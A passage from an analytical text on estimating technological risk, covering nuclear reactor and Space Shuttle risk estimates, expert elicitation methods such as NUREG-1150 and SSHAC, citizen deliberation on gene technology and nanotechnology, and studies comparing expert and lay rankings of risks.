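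If the central estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one in about 400 reactor-years of US experience was only 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the stated range, the chance was about 10%. The accident was a reason to suspect the central estimate, but one accident could not show how far off that estimate was.

### Comparing the estimates with the accident record

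The table below gives the number of core-damage accidents that WASH-1400's rates would predict for two longer records. The US figures come from the NRC's answers to common questions about risk assessment. The world figures run to the end of 2012 and come from *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014).

| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Expected at 1 in 4,000 |
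|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 3,840 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| World, Fukushima counted as three | 15,247 | 8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| World, Fukushima counted as one | 15,247 | 6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

From the US record, the NRC calculates a wide 90% range for the rate, from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, which includes WASH-1400's central estimate. The worldwide record is clearly worse than that estimate, but it includes Chernobyl and two gas-cooled reactors in France, while WASH-1400 covered only US water-cooled designs.

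The estimates also depend on which accidents analysts count. Some count 11, including those at early experimental reactors, and others count three. The worldwide estimates that the NRC collected range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,250, and one estimate for a group of boiling-water reactors similar to those at Fukushima is 1 in 500.

Raju mainly disputed the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer designs, between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1.4 million. He calculated that the accident record makes such low rates practically impossible, even if safety had improved quickly. The NRC objects to pooling all the world's reactors because they differ in design and location, and because operators changed them after earlier accidents. This is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular new plant, but it isn't evidence for a rate of 1 in a million, which nobody could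 confirm from experience for a very long time.

Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to estimate the rate of core damage, mainly for second-generation Western reactors. They found major safety improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate similar to the industry's own estimate in its risk assessments. This is the best evidence here that the assessments are about right, although the method uses parts of those assessments to judge how close each near miss came to disaster.

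The NRC reports that recent estimates for US plants range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Their median is about 1 in 20,000, the same figure Rasmussen's team gave in 1975. However, the newer estimates cover more causes, such as fires and earthquakes.

### NUREG-1150 and formal elicitation

In December 1990, the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of accident risks at five US plants. Critics had faulted an early draft for relying on informal judgements from a narrow group of specialists, so the study team set up a formal elicitation for the final version. The elicitation focused on questions that mattered to the result and that experiments had not settled, such as whether a containment building would survive if molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel under pressure.

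Panels included specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry. They received training in probability, heard presentations on each question, and then had time to prepare their own analyses. After the panel discussed these analyses, a trained interviewer elicited each expert's probabilities separately, and the experts recorded their reasons. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights, without first testing the experts as Cooke's model does. They then used a computer to sample repeatedly from the combined distributions and show how the disagreements affected the final risk. A committee that included Rasmussen also reviewed the 1989 draft for the NRC.

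These steps answered many of the complaints in the Lewis review. Readers could now see which judgements drove the result and who disagreed about them. But the steps did not necessarily produce wider ranges. At Surry in Virginia, one of the two plants in WASH-1400, the estimate for accidents that began inside the plant ran from about 7 to 130 per million reactor-years, a factor of about 20, compared with 25 in WASH-1400. The new range had a better basis, but no accident record could show whether it was wide enough.

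Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed somewhat safer plants. The estimates for earthquakes were much less settled.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern US, so there are few measurements of how strongly they shake the ground. In the 1980s, two groups asked experts to estimate the earthquake danger at dozens of reactor sites there. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the electricity companies. Both groups asked them where earthquakes might start, how often they would occur and how the shaking would weaken with distance.

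Their average estimates differed widely. NUREG-1150 combined the same models of two plants with each group's earthquake estimates and published both sets of results:

| Plant | Mean core damage per million reactor-years, Livermore | Same, EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | about 120 | about 25 |
| Peach Bottom | about 77 | about 3 |

By Livermore's figures, earthquakes were a larger threat to Surry than all the accidents that began inside the plant, but by EPRI's they were a smaller one. A regulator's decision about what to fix first would therefore depend on which group of experts it asked.

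The two groups' medians were much closer together than their means. Livermore had used five experts on ground shaking, and one favoured a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others did. That view raised the mean much more than the median, as the 40% estimate did in the earlier pooling example. Livermore published results with and without that expert. It later repeated much of the elicitation with more feedback to the experts, and its averages fell much closer to EPRI's.

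The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that many of the problems came from the way the groups had organised the work rather than from disagreements about seismology. Experts had acted as advocates for their own models, or had misunderstood what the organisers wanted them to estimate.

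SSHAC's procedure separates these roles. **Proponents** argue for a particular model. **Evaluators** examine all the credible models, including those they don't favour, and judge how much weight each deserves. In the most demanding version, a **technical facilitator/integrator** runs the discussions, challenges the evaluators and takes responsibility for the combined result. Reviewers follow the process as it happens, so they can object while changes are still possible. The procedure aims to represent the views that the whole technical community would hold if everyone had seen the same evidence, including minority views in proportion to their support.

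The procedure has four levels of effort. At level 1, a small team reviews the literature, while levels 3 and 4 involve workshops and large groups of experts. A level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern US began in 2008 and was published in 2012. The procedure makes it harder for one unexplained opinion to dominate the average, but it relies on the facilitator to judge whether an expert who disagrees with the rest is eccentric or is right before everyone else.

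### The Space Shuttle

The US space agency, NASA, tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from the method because its estimates had such large uncertainties. In January 1986, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the program's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, described NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

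In his memoir *"What Do You Care What Other People Think?"* (1988), Feynman recalls asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that a main engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. A safety officer had counted past rocket launches and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate for mature solid-fuel rockets just below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

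NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |

The two losses effectively rule out the managers' figure but do not confirm the engineers' figure, since any constant rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 20 would be reasonably consistent with the record. The rate was probably not constant. NASA analysts who knew of both accidents later estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If these estimates are right, the engineers were much closer than their managers but still too optimistic in 1986.

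Managers also misread earlier warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before *Challenger*, and NASA treated the damage as acceptable because nothing worse had happened. Foam had broken off the fuel tank many times before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. In both cases, NASA thought the shuttle was safe because it had survived earlier flights, even though those near misses were evidence that a failure could happen.

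### Why the estimates went wrong

The most serious errors involved accidents that the models left out or treated as a string of independent failures. Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had missed anything that would change the overall risk much. Fukushima shows how wrong a calculation that assumes independence can be when failures share a cause. As Raju points out, the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

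Experts who work in the same system can also share assumptions without noticing. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared risk assessments for similar reactors in Japan and the US. The Japanese estimates of core damage from internal causes were about ten times lower on average. New safety equipment could explain roughly a factor of two. The rest appears to come largely from modelling choices, such as lower assumed failure rates for pumps and generators. Averaging estimates from several Japanese teams would not remove an assumption they all share.

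Institutional pressure affected how organisations presented the figures, and sometimes the figures themselves. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary of WASH-1400 was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it did not belong in the report. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers either wanted to reassure the Shuttle's funders or had lost touch with their own engineers. Anonymous answers would help bring out experts' real estimates, but not if the organisation can choose which answers to publish.

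The great advantage of the detailed written estimates was that outsiders could check them. Lewis and colleagues could find the control-rod calculation, see which assumption produced the one-in-a-billion figure, and show that a different assumption gave a very different result. After their review, the NRC's staff searched for regulatory work that had relied on WASH-1400 and identified three cases to reconsider. The managers' figure for the Shuttle had no comparable calculation behind it, so critics could compare it with the record of rocket failures but could not find the source of the error.

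The detail also helped engineers reduce the risk. WASH-1400 traced much of the danger at one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. Plants with that problem had addressed it by the time of the Lewis review. Other corrections were slow. In 1975 the study identified the loss of all electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

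## How lay deliberation works and what it did in earlier technology disputes

Rasmussen's team calculated how often a reactor core would melt and left society to decide whether that frequency was acceptable. Mini-publics are one way to put such a question to ordinary people. Since the late 1980s, public bodies and universities have convened them on gene technology, food irradiation and nanotechnology. Levidow (2022) notes that European state bodies sponsored many of these events because a new technology had caused conflict or was expected to. Such a sponsor may want advice, an end to the conflict, or both.

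### From the question to the official response

The sponsor first sets the panel's question. In 1995, the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all, according to its report *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*. If the Board had asked only how to regulate the treatment, a panel that wanted to reject it would have had to go beyond the question.

Organisers then choose the members. For a large assembly, they usually write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses and draw the panel by lot from the people who volunteer, using quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, region and education (stratification). Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered. Quotas can correct for a shortage of young volunteers, but not for whatever leads some people to volunteer and others not to.

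The choice of quotas also affects how closely a panel reflects public opinion. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated the selection of panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels with quotas for demographics and political party matched the pool's views on climate change no better than panels drawn purely at random. Adding a quota for climate concern itself produced a much closer match. Without a quota for opinion on the main issue, organisers leave the balance of views on it to chance.

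| Process | Members | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Danish gene therapy conference, 1995 | 11 | Four-day conference |
| Dutch forum on healthcare coverage | 24 | Three weekends |
| US National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | 74, in six panels | Two weekends and 18 hours online |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | Six weekends |

The Danish figure comes from Participedia, an online collection of case studies, and the Dutch one from *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020). Costs vary even more than sizes. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member, while France's 150-member climate convention cost more than €5 million.

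Small panels are cheaper, but their makeup varies more by chance. If 36% of a country opposes a technology, a panel of 15 people drawn purely at random has about a 13% chance of containing a majority of opponents. For a panel of 100, the chance is well below 1%.

Members then receive a briefing that largely determines which risks they know about when they start talking. *Citizens' conceptions of the genome* describes a Belgian forum whose booklet presented nine practical cases, from cancer treatment to genetic tests for talent. Fourteen specialists answered members' questions, and the members acted out conflicts such as an employer asking to see a worker's genetic data.

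The choice of witnesses matters because lay people can rarely check technical claims. Experts told the Danish gene therapy panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish practice. A panel can discover that such a claim is disputed only if the organisers invite someone who disputes it or give members time to look into it.

Facilitators then lead discussions, mostly in small groups. They are supposed to draw out quiet members and stay neutral on the subject, but they also decide when a topic has had enough time.

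At the end, the members either write a text that they can all accept or vote. When they rank risks, the voting rule can decide the winner. Suppose 100 members rank three risks as follows:

- 40 members: fraud, then job losses, then a pandemic
- 35 members: a pandemic, then job losses, then fraud
- 25 members: job losses, then a pandemic, then fraud

| Rule | Top priority |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Fraud, with 40 |
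| Run-off between the two risks with the most first choices | Pandemic, by 60 to 40 |
| Two points for a first choice, one for a second | Job losses, with 125 points to 95 and 80 |

The participants hold the same views in every row, so an organiser who picks the rule after hearing the discussion can pick the result, much as an analyst can by choosing how to pool experts' probabilities.

Finally, the panel delivers its report, and the sponsor may respond. Sponsors rarely promise to adopt the recommendations. Members can usually expect, at most, a public reply in which the government states which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

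### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and give independent advice. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, in which about 10 to 15 lay people studied a technology, questioned experts in public and wrote an agreed report. The Board passed each report to Parliament and the press. According to Participedia, the Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011.

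The first panel, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on genetically modified animals in a research programme. The panel may have influenced that decision, but Danish politicians were already wary. A 1986 law had imposed a virtual ban on releasing genetically modified organisms (Toft, *Denmark*, 1996). Denmark relaxed the ban in 1991 in response to a European directive, so the panel's advice was only one of several pressures on policy.

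In 1989, a conference considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and microbes. Parliament then decided against irradiating any food except dry spices. This is a better example of influence because the decision was specific and stayed in place for years, although Parliament might have reached it without the panel.

For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish Parliament about the conferences. He concluded that participation should assist the political process and not replace it. The Danish Board of Technology was well placed to assist because it had a standing link to Parliament, which most later organisers lacked.

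Other countries copied the method, often to discuss food biotechnology. Britain's first consensus conference, in 1994, was about genetically modified food (Marris and Joly). In March 1999, Denmark, Canada and Australia all held conferences on food biotechnology, which *Publics at the technology table* compares (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001). A Danish panel on GM food asked for very strict regulation and full information for consumers, but not for a complete ban.

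The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, despite a quarter-century of well-regarded conferences. A private foundation took over its work and still runs consensus conferences, but without the Board's status as a public body.

### GM Nation?

In the late 1990s, British shoppers and campaigners turned against genetically modified (GM) food. Protesters attacked fields where the government was testing the effects of GM crops on wildlife. In 2001, an advisory commission called for a public debate before any decision to grow the crops commercially. The government agreed the next year and planned the debate alongside a review of the science and a study of the economics.

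The organisers of the debate, GM Nation?, wanted the public to choose the issues, so in November 2002 they began with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each, eight of them for people with no particular involvement in the subject. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the steering board, recalls in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2004) that GM crops were not high on people's list of worries. When moderators pressed further, people mostly raised concerns about who controlled the technology, who made the decisions and whether consumers would still have a choice, which a panel of toxicologists would probably not have put first.

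The main debate lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. About 20,000 people attended meetings that ranged from six large regional events to more than 600 local ones, and the organisers collected 36,557 feedback forms. Because anyone could choose to attend, the debate was not a mini-public.

As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people for ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Recruiters aimed for a broad demographic mix and, according to the Open University, excluded people who already knew much about the controversy or had taken part in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject on their own and kept diaries.

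The feedback was overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. The campaign site GMWatch republished part of the official report in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In a sample of the written answers, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The steering board tested for bias by comparing people who had attended earlier meetings on GM with those who had not, and found no significant difference. But both groups had chosen to fill in a form, so the comparison could not show what the rest of the public thought.

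The official evaluators commissioned a survey that put the same attitude questions to 1,363 people who had not volunteered, with the results weighted to match the British population. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) gives the main results. Only 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and about two in five did neither. Most people in both groups thought too little was known about long-term health effects, including 85% of the survey sample and 93% of the people who returned forms. But 56% of the survey sample thought GM crops could help developing countries, compared with 13% on the forms. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that ambivalence existed alongside outright opposition, and that organisers should include a representative survey whenever they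 want to measure public attitudes.

The 77 recruited people were more open-minded than the volunteers at first, but the steering board reported that their attitudes hardened as they learned more. They became more convinced that nobody knew enough about long-term health effects, though they remained more willing than committed opponents to accept some benefits. This result is the most relevant to deliberation because it shows how ordinary people responded to information. It is also fragile, because there were few participants, they chose much of their own reading during a hostile newspaper campaign, and there was no control group.

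*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) presents the reflections of the debate's evaluators, who had behind-the-scenes access. They judged the debate against criteria such as representativeness, independence, early involvement and influence. People enjoyed the workshops and the large meetings, and generally thought the organisers ran them fairly. But the participants were unrepresentative, time was short, and the steering board had not settled its objectives when the first workshop took place. Grant described the briefing material as a "dull as ditchwater" compromise between scientists, who wanted statements of fact, and others, who wanted to include opinions.

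The debate still had public support as a method. In the evaluators' survey, 77% said such debates would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies (Pidgeon 2004, *Perceptions and Public Policy*).

### The parallel reviews and the government's decision

The government's chief scientific adviser chaired the science review's 26-member panel. The UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) summarises its findings. The panel judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops to be very low, but found too little information to predict how the weedkillers used with some of them would affect wildlife over the long term. It recommended judging each crop separately. In the economics study, the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit found that existing GM crops offered limited short-term benefits, partly because shoppers and supermarkets did not want them.

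Grant's team passed the questions from the early workshops to both reviews, and he thought the science review was better for it. Ian Coates, who led the economics study, was less satisfied. Nobody managed the three strands as one project, so they did not fit together well. The science panel reported in July 2003, as the public debate was ending, too late to inform most of the meetings. No one had agreed how ministers should weigh a finding of very low risk against a finding of deep public mistrust.

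On 9 March 2004, Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, told Parliament that she opposed GM beet and oilseed rape but accepted one type of GM maize with conditions (Hansard 2004). Her decision followed the results of the field trials, in which the GM beet and rape were worse for many groups of wildlife than ordinary varieties and the maize was better. John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, objected that the debate had shown 90% of the public opposed to growing GM crops, although the participants were self-selected volunteers. Beckett answered that the commission had never intended the debate as a referendum.

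Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on the decision. Beckett cited public caution to support labelling and rules to separate GM crops from others, but she also had scientific and commercial reasons for these. Three weeks later, Bayer abandoned the maize it had developed. Consumers may have had more effect on GM farming through supermarkets than through the debate.

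The process was also slow. More than two years passed between the commission's recommendation and the decision, though the public meetings lasted only six weeks.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

*National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes six panels that American researchers ran at the same time in March 2008. The panels discussed how nanotechnology and related fields might enhance human abilities, for example through brain-computer implants. Participants, who each received $500, read a 61-page briefing, met in their own cities for a weekend, and joined the other panels for nine two-hour online sessions, where they questioned five experts. Each panel then met for a second weekend to write its city's report.

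The organisers recruited through advertisements, not by random invitation. Cobb (2011) reports in *Creating informed public opinion* that more than 350 people applied but only 11 were Republicans. Of the 89 people selected, 44% were Democrats and 9% were Republicans. The organisers tried and failed to attract more applicants who were not Democrats. Quotas could not have produced a politically balanced panel from that pool.

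To measure learning, Cobb asked participants six factual questions before and after the forum. Because people can guess correctly, he also calculated a second score that took their confidence into account. A correct answer earned two points if the participant was very confident and none if it was a guess, while a confident wrong answer lost a point. Participants learned a significant amount, and their trust in others and confidence in their own ability to take part in politics also rose.

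Participants' views became more cautious. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards. The share who thought most scientists were confident about the benefits rose from 92% to 96%, so the added caution did not come from a belief that scientists were worried. Support for a government guarantee of access, if enhancements proved too expensive for the average American, rose from 57% to 63%.

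Cobb had no control group, and participants also talked and read outside the sessions, so he could not attribute all of these changes to deliberation. He also could not say whether a good briefing document alone would have taught them as much for less money. He concluded that consensus conferences were not obviously better than other ways of informing public opinion.

The six reports offer a partial test of stability:

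| Concern or recommendation | Panels that included it |
|---|---|
| Effective regulation | 6 of 6 |
| Public information and education | 6 of 6 |
| Fair access | 5 of 6 |
| Safety monitoring and international standards | 5 of 6 |
| Privacy | 4 of 6 |
| Terrorist or unexpected military uses | 3 of 6 |
| Environmental damage | 3 of 6 |

The panels agreed on general principles but differed on particular dangers. A government that had convened only one of them would have had an even chance of hearing nothing about terrorism. Independent panels would probably agree less than the table suggests, because these six all used the same briefing and heard each other's concerns online. General support for regulation is easy to reproduce, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which risk to address first.

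Organisers of the National Citizens' Technology Forum told recruits that the aim was to advise policymakers, but the forum had no formal link to any. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* questions whether the forum's recommendations could affect policy at all.

### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes groups more extreme. If most members lean one way at the start, they hear more arguments for that side, and some move with the majority to fit in. Psychologists call the result group polarisation. In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups, with liberals meeting in Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives in Colorado Springs. Afterwards, the liberal groups were generally more liberal, the conservative groups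 were more conservative, and members of the same group disagreed less, even in their private answers.

The political scientist James Fishkin reached a different result with deliberative polls, a method he invented. Organisers recruit a random sample of a few hundred people, give them a balanced briefing and divide them at random into moderated groups. Participants question competing experts, then answer a private questionnaire without having to agree. Fishkin and three colleagues later examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. They found that groups did not routinely or strongly polarise and, if anything, moved slightly towards the centre.

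The most obvious explanation is that Sunstein's groups were like-minded by design, while random assignment puts people who disagree together in most of Fishkin's groups. Fishkin's participants also had moderators and material from both sides, and could answer privately without first drafting a common position. A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund suggests that moderation matters even in like-minded groups. These groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but a facilitator and rules for discussion largely prevented this.

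The technology panels fall between these designs. The American forum had facilitators and a vetted briefing, but its membership was politically lopsided and each panel was required to agree. Participants still moved away from the optimism most of them started with, whereas polarisation would have strengthened it. In GM Nation?, the recruited groups began uneasy and became more so. That could be polarisation or a reasonable response to learning how much was uncertain, and we cannot distinguish the two from the before-and-after answers.

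### Unequal speaking

Even on a balanced panel, some members can speak much more than others. In a 2012 experiment with five-person groups, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women spoke much less than men when they were a minority and the group decided by majority vote. The gap closed when the group had to decide unanimously. Requiring unanimity may therefore help a minority to speak, but it also puts more pressure on them to give way. Organisers can avoid some of these problems by having facilitators share out speaking time and then holding a secret vote.

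Speaking time is not enough to determine who had influence, because someone can talk at length without persuading anybody, and a single good question to a witness can change a panel's direction.

### How often governments act on the advice

The broadest figures on what happens to recommendations come from a 2020 OECD review of nearly 300 deliberative processes. The review had implementation data for 55 of them, and in about three-quarters of those, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. This probably overstates the usual success rate, because organisers are more likely to track recommendations that are acted on. Many of the processes also concerned local matters such as town planning, where a council can act quickly and with little political risk.

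A count of implemented recommendations includes those the government already intended to carry out. Vague advice also inflates the count, because almost any later rule appears to satisfy a panel's call for "strong regulation".

Ireland has the clearest cases of lay deliberation influencing national decisions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the country's mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion. The government put both matters to referendums, and voters approved the changes in 2015 and 2018 respectively. Each panel had an official mandate and a question that a yes-or-no referendum could settle. During GM Nation?, by contrast, ministers were waiting for other evidence, and no one was obliged to read the American forum's reports.

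## What happens when experts and lay people rank the same risks

During GM Nation?, scientists estimated dangers while people at public meetings argued about who controlled the technology, so their findings were hard to compare. Since the 1970s, researchers have made more direct comparisons by asking specialists and lay people to rank the same list of risks. The rankings often differ, and how a government should respond depends on why. Lay people may be wrong about how many people a hazard kills, in which case they need better information, or they may care about something besides deaths, which a ranking by deaths leaves out.

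### Thirty activities and technologies

In the best-known study, *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to home appliances. Three groups came from Eugene, Oregon: 40 people from the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students and 25 members of a business and service club. The fourth was made up of 15 people from around the US who worked on risk professionally, including an economist, a lawyer and a biologist.

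The researchers asked everyone to consider the risk of dying from each item across US society. Participants put the items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the most risky:

| Item | League | Students | Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
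| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores closely followed the number of deaths each item caused per year. For the 25 items with usable death estimates, the correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match.

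League members and students feared a nuclear disaster, even though they gave nuclear power the lowest death estimate on the list for an average year. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The worst accident in Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study would have killed 3,300 people soon after it happened, not counting later cancers, and the study put the odds against it at about 2 million to 1 per year.

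Respondents' answers are hard to judge because they did not say how likely they thought a disastrous year was. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year should add 100 deaths to the yearly average if the chance of such a year is 1 in 1,000, but almost nothing if it is 1 in 2 million.

### Dread and the unknown

The researchers also asked each group to rate the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it and whether it could kill many people at once. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with estimates of deaths, predicted the League's and students' risk scores almost perfectly. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

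However, the experts rated the characteristics of each risk much as the lay groups did. They agreed that nuclear power was unusually dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but did not count those qualities as part of its "risk". Some of the disagreement was therefore about what "risk" means.

Many of the characteristics rise and fall together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related ratings to a few dimensions. In later work on 81 hazards, Slovic and his colleagues described two main factors. **Dread** combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. **Unknown** describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread was more closely related than unknown to how risky people thought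 a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

These strong relationships come from group averages, which hide differences between individuals. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objects in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained and that novelty matters little. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since someone who already opposes nuclear power may call it dreadful and risky for that reason.

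### Are experts really different?

Fifteen people from assorted professions are a weak basis for conclusions about experts in general. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately than lay people. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic characteristics associated with views of risk, so the researchers could not tell how much of a gap came from expertise.

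A sounder test compares lay people with experts from one field on questions those experts face at work. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared insurance underwriters' and university students' estimates of how often various conditions kill people. The underwriters did only slightly better. Both groups ranked the causes of death well, but they overestimated the chances of dying and underestimated how much more likely some causes were than others. A ranking can therefore be sound even when the probabilities behind it are badly wrong. Such a ranking can help a regulator put risks in order, but not decide how much more to spend on the first than on the fifth.

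Experts differ most clearly from the public on risks they manage themselves, which Sjöberg says they rate as drastically smaller than the public does. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated all the hazards of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. Experts may know their own safeguards better than outsiders do, or they may trust them too much, and comparing rankings cannot show which. The same doubt applies to AI, because many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them.

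### Unfinished Business

In 1986, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, asked his staff to compare all the problems the agency might address. About 75 managers and specialists spent some nine months on the comparison, which the EPA published in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, describes how they did it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

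The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. Four work groups each ranked the problems on one type of risk: cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. They did not combine the four rankings, because that would have required weighing different kinds of harm against each other, such as cancers against ruined wetlands. No problem ranked high on all four or low on all four.

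The work involved more judgement than the staff had expected. For instance, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The work groups had to guess whether the known chemicals were a small part of the problem or whether the agency had studied them first because they were the worst.

An article by Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, in the EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compares the staff's rankings with polls that the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. Roper's data ranked 15 environmental risks:

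| Problem | EPA staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low (15th) |

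The EPA's actual priorities were closer to the public's ranking than to its own staff's. Congress's auditors at the GAO later reported the same pattern in spending. Hazardous waste sites received extensive federal resources, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less. The GAO attributed part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental laws governing the EPA, which left it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another.

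A mismatch between risk and effort can be sensible. Factories' water pollution may have ranked lower because the EPA had spent years controlling it, and the risk could return if the agency stopped. This does not explain the waste sites, where risks looked low even without much past effort. The staff also had not studied what it would cost to reduce each risk, and the largest risk is not always the best place to spend money, as the earlier fraud and pandemic example showed. Morgenstern suspected that the first steps against a neglected problem would be good value but acknowledged nobody had done the analysis. EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the project with a committee of 39 specialists and in 1990 advised the agency to focus on where it could reduce risk the most.

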